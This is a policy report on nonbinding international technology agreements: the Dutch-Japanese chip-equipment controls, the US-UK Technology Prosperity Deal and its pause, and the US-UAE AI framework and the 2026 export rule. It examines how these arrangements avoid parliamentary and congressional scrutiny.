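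Officials had probably compared lists of machines, because the rules overlap so much and were published within six weeks of each other. Only a few steps in chipmaking are hard to replace, so engineers in two countries might pick some of the same machines independently, but probably not this many.

### What members of parliament could find out

Boutkan, another Volt member, asked the most direct question about the understanding, which was what guarantee the minister had that Japan would join the measures that the three countries "have agreed". In her reply of 11 April, Schreinemacher neither confirmed nor denied an agreement. She said that Japan, like the Netherlands, decided its own policy, and pointed to the list that Tokyo had just published. Boutkan also asked whether she would withdraw the Dutch measures if Japan adopted only those that hardly affected its own companies. She said no,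 because the cabinet had weighed the Dutch interests for itself, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2023). Taken at face value, her answer means that the Dutch measures did not depend on Japan's.

Eppink, of the right-wing party JA21, asked why the March letter had not named China. In a reply published in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2023), the minister said that Dutch export policy was "country-neutral" and that officials judged each application separately, taking the destination into account. She added that the regulation would have no end date but that a minister could always withdraw it.

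Members of the Dutch house had the March letter sixteen weeks before the regulation was published, as well as closed briefings and committee debates, and could have used that time to press for changes. But they did not have the text or terms of any promise to Washington, and they did not get a vote. A treaty would normally have needed parliament's approval, but no step between the talks and the ministerial regulation required it. The house could still pass a motion, which would not have bound the minister, or withdraw its confidence from her.

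Japan's parliament, the Diet, had no vote on the ordinance either. The public could comment on the draft, and CISTEC did so to raise the question of international coordination. In June 2021 an advisory council had recommended that the few countries holding a key technology should control it together. CISTEC welcomed the new rules as a first step in that direction, but wrote in *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023) that it was somewhat puzzled by the gap between that recommendation and the minister's explanation. It wanted the government to say plainly that the measure was part of cooperation with like-minded countries.

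Both governments had some grounds for calling these national decisions. The Dutch cabinet had adopted its framework for judging chip technology exports in December 2020, almost two years before the American controls, and the Japanese council's advice also predated them. CISTEC counted ten deposition items on the Japanese list that the corresponding American entry did not cover. Neither country followed the United States in singling out China. But according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023), the United States had lobbied Japan for months, and Japan and the Netherlands had agreed in principle to join it. The three governments probably agreed on the timing and a common set of machines, and left Japan and the Netherlands to decide the legal form and the rest of their own lists.

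### Later tightening and the MATCH Act

The understanding did not stop the United States from acting alone. In October 2023, less than nine months after the Washington talks, it restricted another of ASML's machines. American rules can apply to a foreign machine that contains American components, so ASML now needed Washington's permission to sell it to China. Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China* reported that members of the Christian Democrats, D66 and Volt questioned Schreinemacher about this and wanted the cabinet to defend the company more firmly.

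The partners then tightened their own rules at nearly the same time. Japan revised the thresholds for seven of its 23 items from 8 September 2024. According to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), the ministry had again considered other countries' controls and wanted a level playing field. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the Government of the Netherlands announced a wider licence requirement on 6 September and repeated that this was "not an export ban". The change brought two older immersion models under Dutch licensing, so the Dutch government took back decisions that the United States had been making since the previous October. A further Dutch amendment, published in the Staatscourant (2025) in January, took effect on 1 April 2025, and another followed in November. Each change needed only the signature of a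 minister or state secretary.

By 2026 the main dispute was about servicing. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, and Schreinemacher had told Eppink in 2023 that staff from the Netherlands were always involved in setting up ASML's systems and getting them to work. A bill in the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, could require a licence to service advanced machines for certain customers, including machines already delivered. Officials would refuse these licences by default.

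The bill would also instruct the US government to persuade allies to adopt country-wide controls on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, again with a presumption of refusal. If allies missed set deadlines, the United States could restrict their exports under its own law. This is nearly the opposite of the Dutch policy of naming no country and judging each case separately. The Dutch account of the bill comes from written answers that trade minister Sjoerdsma gave on 15 June 2026 (Tweede Kamer 2026). As a member of parliament, Sjoerdsma had asked in December 2022 what the cabinet had agreed.

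One question was how the bill fitted with existing bilateral and multilateral export control agreements. Sjoerdsma cited the EU's Dual-Use Regulation as the governing law and objected to American rules that reach into other countries, but did not mention the 2023 understanding. If the Americans had promised anything in return for the Dutch controls, such as restraint in their later demands, parliament could not hold them to it because the terms were unpublished. The prime minister and two other ministers had raised their objections during a royal visit to the United States, and the government had also raised them with members of Congress. In mid-June the House and Senate still had separate texts, and neither had set a date for further action on its own.

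Sjoerdsma declined to predict how China would respond if the bill passed. But he noted that a Chinese decree already allowed countermeasures against foreign laws of this kind. He also noted that Beijing had announced a list of foreign organisations and individuals that help carry out such laws. A Dutch company that refused to service a Chinese customer's machine because of the American law might be put on that list.

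## The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal

The United States and Britain signed their technology memorandum on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, and published the full text the same day. Members of Parliament could therefore read it, unlike Dutch and Japanese legislators, who could not read the 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines. But MPs had no vote on the memorandum, and three months later the United States stopped work under it while pressing Britain over its digital tax, online safety law and food rules.

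The memorandum is nonbinding and builds on a trade deal that is also nonbinding. In May 2025 the two governments announced the general terms of an Economic Prosperity Deal, which lowered some tariffs and left many other subjects for later talks. Both governments recognised in the text that it was not legally binding, and Congress had no formal role in it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations* (2026).

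### What the memorandum says about AI

The drafters followed most of the State Department's advice on nonbinding documents. In the White House's memorandum of understanding between the US and UK governments, the two governments are "Participants" that "intend" to cooperate. The text covers AI, nuclear energy, quantum technology and other subjects, including research security and 6G telecommunications.

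The AI part lists eight areas of work, and the most concrete ones concern research. American and British science agencies are to set up joint programmes on subjects such as biotechnology, cancer medicine and fusion energy, with joint funding opportunities and time on publicly supported computers. NASA and the UK Space Agency are to develop AI models for space missions. Other items cover workforce training, automated laboratories, secure data centres and AI hardware.

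On regulation, the governments intend to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", and on trade, they intend to promote exports of chips, data centres and models as a complete package. The memorandum does not name a law that either country should change and contains no promise about export licences. An opponent of a future British AI bill might quote the line on policy, but it is too vague to settle an argument.

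The last item concerns the two governments' AI testing institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Both examine advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Under the memorandum, the institutes would work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. It does not mention joint tests of particular models or how the governments should respond to a serious danger found in testing. The two governments had already signed a memorandum on AI testing in April 2024, so this part mostly continued existing work.

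The nuclear part sets targets of two years for reviewing reactor designs and one year for licensing sites, and aims for full independence from Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. The AI part has no deadlines or figures, even though the drafters were evidently willing to put precise targets in a nonbinding text.

### Money, deadlines and exit

The memorandum states that it does not create, and is not intended to create, legally binding obligations. It does not commit either government to spend money, and cooperation is to take place within each country's existing laws. Either government may discontinue the memorandum by written notice. The two governments would then agree on an end date or, if they did not agree, expect it to end 180 days after the notice.

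Ministers from both countries are to form a working group within six months of the date the memorandum becomes operative. The group would set priorities and oversee joint projects. The governments intend to hold formal discussions within twelve months of that date, and every year afterwards, to assess progress and decide what to do next.

The memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, not on a fixed date. It does not specify how much progress counts as substantive, which government decides, or how anyone else would find out. If the memorandum never became operative, the six-month period for setting up the working group never began.

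Many nonbinding texts take effect when signed. This one was tied to the trade deal, which let either government hold back without sending a notice of discontinuation, and the United States soon did.

### Why Parliament had no vote

Under Britain's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 (CRaG), the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament and wait 21 sitting days before ratifying it, counting only days on which both Houses sit. If neither House objects, the government may ratify. If only the House of Lords objects, ministers can still ratify after explaining why. An objection by the House of Commons starts another period of 21 sitting days, and the Commons can object again, so in principle it can keep delaying ratification.

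In practice these powers are weak. Lord Goldsmith, the outgoing chair of the Lords International Agreements Committee, told peers in March 2026 that the Commons' power to delay was "more theoretical than real". Governments tend to refuse time for a debate, and without one the Commons cannot object. The Lords can at most ask ministers to reconsider, according to Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster* (2026).

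None of this applied to the technology deal. Section 25 of the act defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that is binding under international law. Two states made the memorandum in writing, but its disclaimer keeps it outside the definition. Ministers therefore did not have to lay it before Parliament or wait before carrying it out.

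In 1924 Arthur Ponsonby, a junior foreign minister, promised to lay treaties before Parliament for 21 days. He also said that the government wanted Parliament to supervise other commitments that might involve "international obligations of a serious character", even if there was no signed document. The 2010 act put part of this practice into law but did not mention the wider undertaking. Parallel Parliament's *Rwanda* (2023) records a complaint by Lord Kerr, a former head of the diplomatic service, that ministers now treat the act as having ended that undertaking, although they did not say so at the time.

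Even under Ponsonby's wording, ministers could have argued that a text disclaiming all obligations did not bind the nation. But Parliament has lost the government's general promise to tell it about important informal commitments. Britain also has no central register of signed memoranda, so members learn of one only if the government chooses to announce it.

### The Rwanda precedent

The clearest British precedent is an asylum memorandum with Rwanda, which the government published on 14 April 2022. Under it, Britain could send people who had arrived illegally to Rwanda, where their asylum claims would be considered. They would have no right to return and revive a claim in Britain. The memorandum took effect on signature and was meant to last five years.

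The House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Rwanda* (2022) criticised the use of a memorandum instead of a treaty. Rwanda had promised safe accommodation, health support and fair treatment of claims, but the people it received could not enforce those promises because the document was only a political agreement. The committee called this "unacceptable" and said that agreements with fundamental effects on people's rights should be treaties. It did not address whether the policy was lawful, because the High Court was considering that question.

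The committee also objected that the government had avoided meaningful scrutiny. It proposed that, if a treaty was impossible, ministers should deposit such a memorandum in the libraries of both Houses at least 21 sitting days before carrying it out, and arrange a debate if asked. The government sent no evidence to the inquiry. When the Lords debated the report in February 2023, one speaker said the memorandum had "allowed the Government to bypass Parliament", according to Parallel Parliament (2023).

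The government later made a treaty with Rwanda in response to a Supreme Court judgment against the policy. Parliament then had a formal procedure to use. The committee found that the treaty improved the earlier protections but was not ready for ratification, because the arrangements it relied on were incomplete (UK Parliament, *Rwanda Treaty should not be ratified until its safeguards have been implemented*, 2024). The Lords voted to delay ratification, but the government ratified the treaty anyway.

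The argument about scrutiny from the Rwanda case also applies to the technology deal, because in both cases the government's choice of form decided whether Parliament had a procedure for reviewing the agreement. The argument about unenforceable rights does not apply, since nobody's asylum claim or personal safety depends on a memorandum about AI research. Even where Parliament has a procedure, its power is limited, as the Lords' objection did not stop the Rwanda treaty.

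In the March 2026 debate, Goldsmith said that the enhanced procedures for trade agreements do not cover some important commitments, including memoranda and the tariff understandings with the United States. Ministers usually reply that they need flexibility and that Parliament can examine any legislation needed to carry out an agreement. Goldsmith answered that the policy is already fixed by the time Parliament examines the legislation, and that some agreements need no legislation.

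In its response to the committee, the government said it would treat nonbinding instruments like other significant policy commitments and give Parliament "appropriate and timely information". One peer replied that information is not scrutiny. Another, a former minister, called such agreements useful but, fifteen years after the act took effect, still had to ask how many there were, what sectors they covered and what effect they had had.

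### What ministers told members

Members had no formal procedure, so they relied on written questions. In October 2025 a member asked how the science department was monitoring the technology deal. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, replied on 20 October, describing the planned working group and annual meetings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2025). In another answer that day, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Science and Technology* (2025), Narayan said the memorandum "commits" the two countries to collaborate, which is a stronger word than any in the memorandum itself.

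In November, Narayan named the science and energy secretaries as the ministers in charge and said that officials were working to convene the group, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2025). He did not say whether the memorandum had become operative.

The answers became less informative after the American pause. In December, Baroness Lloyd was asked for an assessment of the reported suspension and its effect on AI cooperation. She replied on 2 January 2026 that the government looked forward to "resuming work". She cited recent progress in quantum research and a fusion venture but gave no assessment of AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026).

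On 14 January, Narayan confirmed that the memorandum created no legally binding obligations and called it a political and policy-level understanding. When a member asked directly whether the deal had been suspended, he answered on 27 January only that the government looked forward to resuming work on it, which implies that work had stopped. Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026) records both answers.

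Members kept asking about the working group. According to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), Narayan said in February that talks with Washington covered governance and delivery timelines, and added in April that ministers had recently hosted senior American officials at a quantum meeting in London. In May a member asked again about the group's establishment and membership. The reply of 5 June, in UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), mentioned continuing ministerial discussions but did not mention a group. If the memorandum had taken effect on signature, the deadline for convening the group would have passed on 18 March.

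In answer to written questions, the government confirmed the deal's legal status and named the responsible departments. Its answers did not establish whether the deal was operative, what Britain had to do to restart it, or what ministers were offering in return. Select committees can go further by holding hearings and publishing reports. The Commons Business and Trade Committee began reviewing economic relations with the United States in April 2026, but it cannot block a memorandum either.

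### The pause and the British rules behind it

British officials confirmed on 16 December 2025 that Washington had paused the deal, after *The New York Times* reported the pause (Free Malaysia Today, *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain*, 2025). Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, cited Section III of the memorandum, which contains the clause on when it becomes operative. China Daily (2025) quoted him as hoping to resume work "once the UK has made substantial progress in implementing its commitments" under the trade deal.

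Section III of the memorandum refers to progress in formalising and implementing the trade deal, which requires work by both governments, but Kratsios described this work as a task for Britain alone. He also referred to British "commitments" under a document that both governments had recognised as nonbinding.

Both sides had done some of what the trade deal described. *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal* (Lentini and Adam, 2026), a review for the trade association BritishAmerican Business, reports that Britain had opened its tariff-free quotas for American beef and ethanol. The United States had cut tariffs on British cars and aircraft parts, but as of the review in December it had not opened the matching quota for British beef or agreed quotas for steel and aluminium. It opened the beef quota in January. The two governments had also reached an agreement in principle on medicines on 1 December,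 two weeks before the pause. Britain could reasonably have argued that progress was already substantive, but the memorandum provided no forum for hearing that argument.

Washington's complaints concerned three areas of British law and regulation:

| British rule | What it does | American objection |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax | Takes 2 per cent of revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users | Discriminates against American companies |
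| Online Safety Act 2023 | Makes online services deal with illegal content, under the regulator Ofcom | Burdens American platforms |
| Food standards | Keep out some American farm products | Restrict agricultural trade |

The tax applies to groups with revenues above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from British users, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). It raises about £800 million a year. City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* reports that the chancellor confirmed shortly before the pause that she would keep the tax.

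Britain does not appear to have promised to give up these rules. When the trade deal was announced in May, the US trade representative said Washington was disappointed that Britain had not agreed to address the tax fully. On food, the general terms affirm that imports must meet the importing country's health standards, according to TechInformed. The trade deal included talks on digital trade and on barriers other than tariffs, so Washington could fairly complain that these talks were slow, but that is a weaker complaint than saying Britain broke its promises.

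British ministers insisted they would not negotiate away digital regulation or taxes. One official briefed on the talks called the American move "hardball negotiating" and told City AM that Britain would stand its ground. A government spokesperson took a milder line in public, saying Britain wanted to resume work as quickly as possible, and both sides planned further trade talks in the new year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

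### A partial restart

The two governments reportedly resumed work on civil nuclear technology in February 2026. In May, Lentini and Adam wrote that most of the deal's workstreams had been paused for several months, with only limited new activity on nuclear energy. Some AI cooperation has since returned through fusion research. On 14 September, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero announced in *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) that the countries were about to sign agreements combining expertise in AI, computing and fusion.

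The governments also continued to sign other nonbinding texts. They agreed on a memorandum on critical minerals in February 2026, and Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration on technology supply chains. The US government's dispute over the technology deal evidently did not extend to every subject the deal covered.

The wider dispute continued after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. Days before he took office, British diplomats tried to reassure the Trump administration that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In late October Kirkwood said the technology deal had been partly revived, but efforts to agree on the digital tax and online safety were still stalled.

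### Did the pause bind anyone?

On one reading, these events show that the memorandum bound nobody. Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* had already compared it to "vapourware", a product that a company announces but may never make. The pause supports part of that description, because Washington stopped work without giving 180 days' notice and Britain had no legal claim. Research on quantum technology and fusion continued, which suggests that some cooperation did not need the deal.

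The other reading is that the memorandum gave the United States leverage over British law. BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* argues that Britain needed the deal more, because it wanted to show investors that it was still attractive after leaving the EU, while Washington regarded Britain as one partner among many. BISI also saw the pause as a warning to France, Italy, Spain and other countries with digital taxes. The conditional clause fits this reading well, because Washington could withhold AI cooperation until it was satisfied on trade, without having to show that Britain had broken any promise about AI.

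These readings are compatible. Because the text created no obligation, Washington was free to stop, and it could then offer to restart in exchange for changes elsewhere. It is harder to tell whether this leverage worked.

So far there is little sign that it did. Ten months after the pause, both the digital tax and the Online Safety Act were still in force. In August 2026 the government signalled that it was willing to reconsider the tax, but this followed a renewed American threat of 100 per cent tariffs, which the administration said was "not a bluff" (Ventura 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Kirkwood, citing Politico, reports that the government wanted to replace the tax with a global arrangement once one existed. That had long been close to its stated policy.

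The threatened tariffs could have hurt British exporters with or without the technology memorandum, and could have done far more damage than a pause in joint research. The tariff threat probably explains most of the movement on the tax. The memorandum committed no funds and promised no chip licences, so Britain lost mainly publicity and some research opportunities when Washington withheld it. Investors may also have become more cautious, but that effect is difficult to separate from doubts about tariffs and Britain's own economy.

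Parliament also keeps a check because the digital tax and the Online Safety Act are both acts of Parliament, which a minister cannot repeal by signing a memorandum. If the government offered to abolish the tax, members would still have to vote on the legislation, but by then Washington would expect the change and might threaten tariffs if they refused. Ministers also have discretion over parts of the online safety rules, which they can sometimes use without a new act.

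The government has not promised an early assessment of such a bargain's effects. In February 2026 a member asked about an impact assessment for the trade deal. Lord Stockwood, a minister, replied that the government completes these when it concludes a free trade agreement (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). He promised to keep the House informed about the final deal's expected economic effects. But the two governments have been carrying out the trade deal in pieces, so a member who waits for the final version could miss several important decisions.

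### Japan, South Korea and the AI companies

The United States signed similar technology memoranda with Japan on 28 October 2025 and South Korea a day later. Like the British deal, they cover AI and quantum technology and set out intended cooperation without making it a treaty obligation. The two countries' much larger investment pledges were kept in separate documents, and these gave Washington more valuable promises to press them on than joint research. With Britain, it tied the technology text itself to trade.

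Britain has also signed memoranda with AI companies, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. These set out shared aims, such as using AI in public services and exchanging technical information with the AI Security Institute. Like the deal with Washington, they fall outside the 2010 act. Even a binding contract with OpenAI would not be a treaty, because a company is not a state. Parliament therefore has to rely on ordinary controls on ministers, including procurement law, audits of spending and committee hearings.

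Computer Weekly's commentary argues that companies like such memoranda because they gain a visible association with the government, which may deter competitors, without committing money. Ministers get an announcement. The warning about publicity is fair, but a nonbinding memorandum also leaves a department free to buy from someone else, which a binding promise might not.

Members have pursued the subject through debates and letters. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, secured a debate on technology sovereignty in March 2026 and then wrote to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's reply, *Dame Chi Onwurah Tech Sovereignty Letter Response* (2026), begins with big technology companies and democratic accountability.

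Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and CoreWeave were among the companies that announced a combined £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the state visit, mostly for AI infrastructure. The government publicised this sum with the technology deal, but the memorandum does not mention it or oblige any company to invest, so legislators could not use the memorandum to hold anyone to the pledges. Kirkwood reports that some of the pledges have since been abandoned, linking to an April 2026 report in *The Guardian* that OpenAI had pulled out.

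## The US–UAE framework on AI and the export rule that followed

In May 2025, four months before the British memorandum, which promised no chips, the United States announced a framework with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that combined Emirati investment in America with American AI technology for Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department cited that framework in July 2026 when it issued a regulation letting the Emirati government and a short list of companies receive advanced AI chips without an export licence. Congress did not vote on the framework, the licences or the regulation.

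### What the two governments published

The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* has four short paragraphs. The two governments "have agreed to establish" a US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, based on "a set of joint commitments". The United States will facilitate technology cooperation, including a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that meets American security standards and is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt site. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The governments will also make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and set up a working group within 30 days. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' version (2025) has the same four paragraphs.

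They do not list the joint commitments, but other announcements describe some of them. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The fact sheet describes an agreement that the two countries "signed" that day, 15 May, so there is probably a longer document, but neither government has released one.

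Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework is binding. The published paragraphs use "will", which the State Department warns may express a legal commitment, and they contain no disclaimer. American officials have called the arrangement a framework, a partnership, an agreement and a deal. The framework appears to be nonbinding, mainly because the administration carried it out under its existing powers, but the full text could show otherwise.

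Reuters' sources said the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, but neither the White House nor the Commerce Department statement included that figure, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

The UAE's investment pledge is hard to check. The UAE promised $1.4 trillion over ten years in March 2025, before the framework existed. The White House fact sheet put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, a fortieth of the pledge. The July 2026 regulation puts UAE investment at more than $1 trillion and does not explain the difference. The higher figure may include pledges, or holdings of shares and bonds. To judge whether the UAE is keeping its pledge, a legislator would first have to find out what the administration counts as investment.

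The Emirati company G42 is to build the ten-square-mile Abu Dhabi site, and American companies are to help operate it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and promises stricter checks on customers' identities. The first project on the site, Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) gave a target of 200 megawatts for 2026, which the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* later raised to 500.

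### The first chip licences

The framework did not change the export rules. Two days before the announcement, the Commerce Department dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. Older rules still required a licence for each sale to the UAE, and officials were slow to grant these licences, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

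In July 2025 the news site Middle East Eye, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that American officials were holding up the sales for fear that China would gain access to the technology, and were weighing whether to sell directly to G42 at all. The *Financial Times* later reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached the Chinese company Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. Two of its sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye. The think tank FDD (2025) treated the transfer as alleged. The account rests on anonymous sources and does not involve AI chips, but it helps explain why some officials did not want to rely on G42's word.

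Microsoft disclosed in early November 2025 that the Commerce Department had licensed it in September to ship Nvidia GB300 chips to the UAE. G42's approval followed on 19 November, when the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions*, 2025). The department did not publish the requirements, and the people who spoke to Hawkins for *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* would not describe them.

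Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would need about 350,000, so G42's licence covered roughly a tenth of the first phase. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. If so, Washington was already using the licences as leverage.

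*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026) describes the approvals as a core part of broader "Compute Diplomacy" in the Gulf. G42's first batch of chips arrived six months after the approvals, in May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*. In the year between the framework and that delivery, the framework constrained the United States only loosely. Officials who disliked the sales could delay them, and the UAE had no public text to cite.

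### The working group meets

The working group was due within 30 days of the agreement. Its first interagency meeting took place on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the announcement. Three days earlier, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the war with Iran made the group's work "even more meaningful", according to The National (2026). The United States and Israel had begun strikes on Iran in February, and Iran had retaliated against the Gulf states.

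Helberg chaired the meeting with the Emirati investment minister, Mohamed Al Suwaidi. Officials from five American departments and the White House science office attended. The State Department's account, reproduced in UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, contains the strongest official language about the framework. The American side stressed that its commitments were "ironclad", including its commitment to the UAE's continued access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The UAE repeated its $1.4 trillion pledge.

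Governments do not usually call a promise ironclad if they want to remain free to drop it. The statement created no new legal duty, but it made a later refusal more embarrassing, even though the public could not read the commitments it invoked. Washington could still back out under the security condition, because American officials would judge whether the UAE had complied.

Both sides also praised G42's "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of controls over its data centres. UAE Preferred (2025) describes it as including regular audits, outside checks and oversight by both governments. G42 was exploring an addition called a common operating picture, meant to let American partners see how the chips are used. According to the UAE Embassy, it would track workloads cryptographically and verify in real time that no unauthorised person had access. The next step was more technical talks on export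 controls and investment screening. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported the State Department's statement on 6 April, eleven days after the meeting.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

American export regulations sort countries into groups. Within Group D, column D:3 lists countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4 lists those that raise concerns about missiles. Group A:5 is for close partners, such as Britain and Australia. Exporters can send many controlled goods to A:5 countries without individual licences under a standing permission called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), provided they keep records and meet other conditions.

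The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, took the UAE out of D:3 and D:4 and put it in A:5 from 10 July 2026. Some of the effects have little to do with AI. Exporters can now use the exception for temporary exports to show a missile-controlled drone at an Emirati trade fair. The special restrictions on goods for missiles and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres no longer apply to the UAE, but missile-related items on the control list still need some form of authorisation.

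The change of group alone would have let almost every Emirati buyer get AI chips without a licence. The regulations require a licence for the most powerful chips worldwide, but under guidance issued since May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces this only for certain country groups and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in some of them. Countries in A:5 are exempt. The rule therefore keeps the licence requirement for the UAE, with exceptions for approved recipients. For less powerful controlled chips, the bureau did this by rewriting the regulation, and for the most powerful ones, by announcing that it would keep enforcing the existing requirement.

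The exceptions are where the framework comes in. The rule gives the Emirati government and approved companies access to advanced computing items without a licence, "consistent with the May 2025 U.S.-UAE Artificial Intelligence Cooperation framework". It treats recipients in the UAE differently:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a licence | STA |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
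| G42 and Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 unless extended | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| MGX | No, but the bureau "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving it | No |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Only if the bureau approves them | Only if the bureau approves them |

Core42 is G42's cloud computing business. MGX is a state-backed investment company that has raised $49 billion for an AI fund, according to Zawya (*Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*).

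An exporter can skip the licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Being listed does not override the separate rules against particular uses and users, such as those connected with weapons programmes. To join the list, a company asks the bureau for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, but need not consult the Defense or Energy Departments. The rule does not specify what a company must submit, as Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* points out.

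G42 and Core42 face a condition that the American companies do not. According to the rule's introduction, they will have to apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027". But the binding text, in a note under the table of Emirati companies, does not mention nationality. It provides that their authorisation expires automatically on that date unless the bureau gives notice. The rule also does not define a US company, which could mean one incorporated in the United States, headquartered there or owned by Americans. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

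The bureau therefore has enough discretion to extend the approval of a company that has changed little, or to let approval lapse for one that has reorganised. In September 2026 G42 was holding exploratory talks with potential investors about raising billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. New American shareholders would help G42 meet the condition under some of these definitions but not others.

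Lawyers who advise exporters disagreed mildly about how far the rule goes. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, called it a "meaningful liberalization", while Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* cautioned that it was narrower than the headlines suggested. Both descriptions are fair, because most Emirati companies still need a licence for AI chips, but the exempt companies include the one building the country's largest data centre and several of its likely tenants.

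### How the bureau made the rule

Section 1753 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the executive to regulate exports of items under American jurisdiction. The act leaves the executive to decide which countries belong in which group, so the bureau needed no new authority to move the UAE to a different one.

American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before the final version takes effect. Section 1762 of the 2018 act exempts export controls from all three steps. It also rules out the usual way of challenging an agency's rule in court. The bureau put the UAE rule on public display on the morning of 10 July, and it was in force that day. The rule was formally published on 14 July.

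Congress wrote the exemption to apply whether the government tightens or loosens controls. It prevents stockpiling before controls tighten, but that reason is much weaker when they loosen. Emirati companies could not have rushed to buy chips during a comment period because they still needed a licence, and chip-security specialists could have used that period to ask about remote access before the change.

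The bureau also classified the rule as "not significant" under a 1993 executive order on regulatory review. Under that order, the White House budget office reviews significant rules, such as those with a large annual effect on the economy, and agencies must assess their costs and benefits. The bureau did not explain the classification in the UAE rule, and it is hard to reconcile with chip purchases for a five-gigawatt site. The bureau estimated only the effects on paperwork. It expected about 50 fewer licence applications a year, saving 25 hours and $950, and some extra record-keeping for exporters who use the exceptions. Classifying the rule as significant would have led to more analysis within the executive branch, but it would not have given Congress a vote.

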